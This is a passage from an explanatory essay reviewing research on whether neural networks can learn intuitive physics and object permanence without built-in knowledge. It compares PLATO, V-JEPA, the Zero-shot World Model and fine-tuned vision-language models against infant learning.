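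A built-in bias can be modest. Lake and colleagues cite 2012 research by Shimon Ullman and two co-workers, which suggests that a tendency to notice things that move other things can start a learner toward understanding agents.

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, agreed that human-like intelligence needs rich internal models and prior knowledge. But they wanted machines to learn their own models with as little hand-engineering as possible, partly because they doubted that anyone could design models by hand for every subject. Lake and colleagues had criticised a neural network that rivalled their character-drawing program, BPL, because it first needed extensive training on other characters. Botvinick and colleagues replied that BPL also depended on earlier experience, because its designers knew from their own lives that people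 write in strokes. The network could also learn to generate faces without any change to its design, whereas BPL's strokes are specific to writing.

Botvinick and colleagues still recommended building in some general assumptions about how scenes are made up of parts and causes. Networks that classify images already have an equally general assumption built in, that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Botvinick and colleagues cited a network with the kind of assumptions they recommended, which learned to predict physical systems. It could also handle a different number of objects than it had seen before, which is one of the tests Lake and colleagues had proposed for bouncing balls.

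The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about how specific the built-in part should be. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) point out that "innate" can refer to the machinery of learning, such as a network's layout and training goal, or to content, such as the concept of an object. Everyone in this dispute accepts some built-in machinery. The harder question is whether a learner also needs built-in content, most obviously the concept of an object.

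### Learning physics from ready-made objects

Botvinick and Battaglia, who co-wrote the commentary, later helped to test a bias towards objects. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called PLATO. For each frame of a video, PLATO receives masks that mark which pixels belong to which object. One network compresses each object into a list of 16 numbers. A second network uses the lists from all the frames so far to compute how the objects affect one another and predict the lists for the next frame.

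The researchers compared PLATO, which describes a scene in eight slots of 16 numbers each, with a "flat" network that describes the whole scene in one list of 128 numbers. The two descriptions are the same size, but the flat network had about four million more adjustable parameters. Both networks learned from 300,000 computer-generated videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding, none of which showed the test events. The tests had 5,000 sets of possible and impossible videos for each of five concepts. The researchers used prediction error to measure surprise. Guessing would pass 50% of the sets.

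| Concept | PLATO | Flat network |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia: objects change direction only as physics allows | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness | 66% | 49% |

The flat network performed at chance on three of the concepts. On directional inertia, its average was close to PLATO's, but its results varied greatly between training runs.

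PLATO also did well on another team's tests, which used unfamiliar shapes such as rabbits and bowling pins. The tests included a rotating screen like the drawbridge in the 1985 experiment with babies. PLATO passed 97% of the sets in one version and 79% in another, without further training.

PLATO averaged 75% across the five concepts when the network that predicts motion learned from only 50,000 training videos, which the researchers count as 28 hours of experience. It did no better with all 300,000. When that network was untrained, PLATO's measured surprise was no higher for impossible events than for possible ones, so the masks alone can't explain its success.

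The infant researcher Susan Hespos, who wrote an editorial on the study, told Scientific American that "learning from experience goes far. But only so far." That is a fair description of the flat network. Comparing that network with PLATO is less informative about infants, because infants have to work out for themselves where one object ends and the next begins. PLATO received that information from the simulator, which also tracked each object from frame to frame. A system that keeps a slot for a ball while a screen hides it already has much of what object persistence requires. Piloto and colleagues acknowledge this help and note that newer methods can learn to separate and track objects from video alone.

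In early experiments, the gap between the two kinds of network was considerably smaller when the training videos were more like the tests. This suggests that dividing a scene into objects helps a network apply what it has learned to new situations, but may not be necessary for learning about familiar ones. PLATO is therefore good evidence for building in a bias towards objects. It is also evidence against building in the physics itself, which PLATO learned.

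Building in more knowledge can still help. In the AGENT test of intuitive psychology, a program with built-in physics and planning did much better than a neural network on scenes left out of training. But the program didn't have to learn how agents plan, so its success doesn't show whether a network could learn this.

### Learning from ordinary video

Garrido and colleagues concluded from their work on V-JEPA that a machine can learn intuitive physics by a general method, without built-in core knowledge. During training, a large block of the picture is missing for the whole length of each video. An encoder turns the visible parts into an internal description, and a predictor uses it to predict the description of the missing block. Training compares this prediction with the description produced by a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which receives the whole video. Nobody labels the objects,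 so if the description separates them, the network must have learned to do this.

Besides scoring high on IntPhys, V-JEPA was right on 66% of pairs in a test called GRASP and 62% in another called InfLevel. The researchers also compared a smaller version with 20 untrained networks, which should succeed only if a test contains accidental clues. On GRASP, the smaller version scored 98% on whether objects have enough support, against 58% for the untrained networks, and 75% on gravity, against 55%. It did not reliably beat them on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suspect that this is because objects seldom interact in the training videos, or because a learner may have to handle objects itself.

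Their case against built-in knowledge also relies on a version of V-JEPA that was trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos and still passed over 70% of pairs for every principle in IntPhys. But the original IntPhys videos contain the telltale noise that Villar-Corrales's team later found, and V-JEPA 2, a newer version, did much worse once the noise was removed. Somebody would need to repeat the 128-hour experiment on the corrected videos before it could support such a strong conclusion.

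Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 had learned that hidden objects still exist. They made simple animations of a moving ball and hid the strip of the picture along its path. They checked whether the predictor's description of that strip was closer to the encoder's description of the strip with the ball or without it. A mid-sized version of the model had scored 84% on IntPhys. In this test, its predictor's description was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes at the moment the ball was hidden, but in none about a quarter of a second later.

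The model did somewhat better with a ball that had stopped moving, keeping it in 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last view of the ball would have kept it in about 97%. The result also depends on how much of the surrounding picture the model receives. When the researchers hid 90% of it, as in the model's original training, this version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the smaller and larger versions did not.

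Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 more steps on animations in which a ball goes into a box that later opens. The share of scenes in which it predicted that the ball would still be there rose from 5% to 100%. This is some evidence against Lake and colleagues' doubt, because the predictor learned about containers through gradient descent, without any change to its architecture. But it doesn't support Garrido and colleagues, because ordinary video had not been enough and the researchers had to design special animations. The extra training also raised the IntPhys score to 93%, but so did training on animations without containers, so that score is a poor measure of whether a model has learned object permanence.

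Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, produced such lessons on a much larger scale. They released 1.5 million training samples, from 150 hand-designed scene generators, to teach permanence and solidity to models that generate video. Whether a model trained this way has learned these principles for itself is debatable, because its designers didn't build the principles into the network but did choose examples that teach them. Botvinick and colleagues' point about BPL applies here too, because the model benefits from its designers' experience.

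### How much an infant has seen

Aw and colleagues count 868 hours of video as about three months of a child's waking life, which works out to 9.6 hours a day. At that rate, a two-month-old has been awake for fewer than 600 hours, and probably far fewer, since newborns sleep most of the day. Infants already expect objects to persist by that age, according to Lake and colleagues' summary. The table uses the same rate to convert the training video of several systems to waking time.

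| System | Unique video | Waking time |
|---|---|---|
| PLATO's motion predictor, smaller training set | 28 hours | 3 days |
| V-JEPA, smallest training set | 128 hours | 13 days |
| Zero-shot World Model, one child's video | 132 hours | 2 weeks |
| V-JEPA, three children's video | 472 hours | 7 weeks |
| Zero-shot World Model, 34 children's video | 868 hours | 3 months |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours | About 490 years |

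Some of these amounts of video are smaller than what an infant sees, but they don't count repeated viewing. Garrido and colleagues gave every version of V-JEPA the same total training, equivalent to 30 years of video, so the version with 128 hours went through its video about 2,000 times. An infant, however, has touch, two eyes and control over its own movements.

Two teams have used video from cameras worn by children. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports that a V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of video from three children scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. The paper concludes that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and suggests adding information about the child's own movements. However, V-JEPA 2 scored only 52% with more than 3,000 times as much video. When every model scores close to chance, the test can't show whether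 a child's video is better or worse than other video. The recordings also began when the children were six months old, when infants already have several of the expectations the model was supposed to learn.

Aw and colleagues had better results with a different kind of network, the Zero-shot World Model. During training, it receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the missing patches. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network can use the few patches from the later frame to infer what moved. After training, the researchers can find an object by shifting one patch of the picture and checking which other parts move with it in the network's prediction.

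The researchers tested the network on short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects. The questions covered support, the transfer of force, and cohesion, which the tests based on impossible events leave out. Trained on the 868 hours of children's video, the network scored close to 100% on almost every type. A version trained on one child's 132 hours did about as well on most of the researchers' tests. V-JEPA 2 also scored close to 100% after its usual training, but not when trained only on the children's video, so the design of the learning system mattered when there was that much less experience to learn from.

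The physics test is easy, however, because the network is shown where the hand ends up, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame is. The test also can't cover object permanence, which requires memory of more than two frames. The network learned which parts of a scene move together, but the researchers supplied the idea that whatever moves together is an object. They built this idea, which is close to one of the principles Spelke attributes to infants, into their method for probing the network rather than into the network itself.

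A machine that learned all of intuitive physics from one child's video would show that such learning is possible, but infants might still start with more built-in knowledge than the machine did. Piloto and colleagues note that research on animals that are active soon after birth suggests these animals have some physical concepts from the start. In humans, they add, the evidence is disputed, and visual experience can affect what infants know.

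### Teaching vision-language models about blocks

Vision-language models are trained on enormous numbers of pictures and texts before they receive any training specific to physics. In *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) investigated whether extra training, known as fine-tuning, could give such models the intuitions they lack. Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the 2016 article, also took part.

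The researchers used a physics engine to make pictures of coloured blocks. In the intuitive physics task, a model judged whether a tower of two to seven blocks would fall. In the causal task, it judged whether any blocks in a pyramid would fall if the red one weren't there. They gave two versions of Qwen2-VL, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, 10,000 pictures with correct answers, usually from only one of the tasks.

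Before this training, the models performed close to chance. Afterwards, models trained on towers of two to four blocks were right on 68% to 83% of new towers of those heights, compared with 62% to 71% for people. They also improved on taller towers, but did less well on them than on short ones. The larger model improved on pyramids of every size, even when it had trained on only some sizes.

But the models did much worse when the pictures or the question changed. A model trained on short computer-made towers beat guessing on photographs of real towers only when the towers had four blocks. Training on towers didn't help with pyramids, or vice versa. This is surprising because the pyramid task also requires judging whether blocks will stand, in this case the two left after the red block is removed from a three-block pyramid. Models trained on both tasks did well on both, so they had the capacity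 to learn them.

The researchers also trained a model on people's answers, which were correct only 63.5% of the time. They measured human agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as their accuracy alone would predict. For example, two judges who are each right about 70% of towers, and make unrelated mistakes, will agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40.

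| Pictures | Kappa after training on correct answers | Kappa after training on people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| New computer-made towers | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Photographs of real towers | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Pyramids | 0.01 | −0.01 |

As with Centaur, training on human data made a model's answers more like people's. This similarity and some of the model's accuracy carried over to photographs, but neither carried over to the causal question.

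These results resemble those of PhysNet in 2016, which also learned to answer one question about towers well. They support Lake and colleagues' suspicion that training on a task doesn't necessarily produce the understanding a person would bring to it. They are weaker evidence that learning can't produce it, because Schulze Buschoff and colleagues adjusted only small add-on parts of fairly small models, and the models trained on both tasks did better on the photographs than those trained on one. A supporter of general learning could reasonably reply that the models needed more varied training.

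### Learning by trial and error

Children learn what happens to blocks by stacking them as well as looking at them, and a 2026 study by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested whether a simple form of interaction would give models more general intuitions. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of towers with one block out of place, and the model had to say how far to move the block. In the interactive condition, it gave 16 answers for each picture and received a score for each based on how close the block came to the best position and whether the tower would stand. In the other condition, it trained on the best answers. Other models learned to judge whether a tower was stable, or to lift a block from the floor onto the tower.

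The model learned the tasks it was trained on both by trial and error and from correct answers. When it had to centre the top block, it earned almost the maximum of 20 points with either method. When it had to judge stability, it was right 94% of the time after trial and error and 97% after training on correct answers.

The models applied what they had learned to new tasks unevenly. Those that had learned to centre the top block scored about zero when the block was on the floor beside the tower, although they only had to move it further in the same direction. They did better at judging whether a tower was stable, which also depends on how far the top block sticks out. The study's table gives 79% for the model trained by trial and error and 62% for the one trained on the best answers, though the text gives 62% for both. If the table is right, interaction helped on this test, a benefit the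 researchers don't discuss. Trial and error did worse when models trained to move a block both sideways and upwards had to move it only sideways. The model trained on the best answers scored 19.3 out of 20, while the one trained by trial and error scored 5.4, partly because it kept giving two numbers when the task called for one.

The researchers found no clear overall advantage for interaction. This is weak evidence about whether handling objects matters to children, because the model made a single move, received a number and never saw the tower fall. In another version, the model saw the results of two earlier moves before choosing a third. It learned that task but then failed the version with a single picture.

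Even before the extra training, when the model's own answers were much less accurate, a simple statistical readout of its internal activity could determine whether a tower was stable. The model may already have contained the relevant information without using it. But in these pictures, a few pixels along the centre line are enough to tell whether a tower is stable, so the readout may have relied only on those pixels.

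Another experiment was more favourable to learning. The researchers took an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that had learned to centre the top block, and gave it a little training in judging stability. It reached high accuracy faster than a model without the earlier training. Lake and colleagues called this learning-to-learn. The other transfer tests couldn't detect it because they didn't train the models on the new task.
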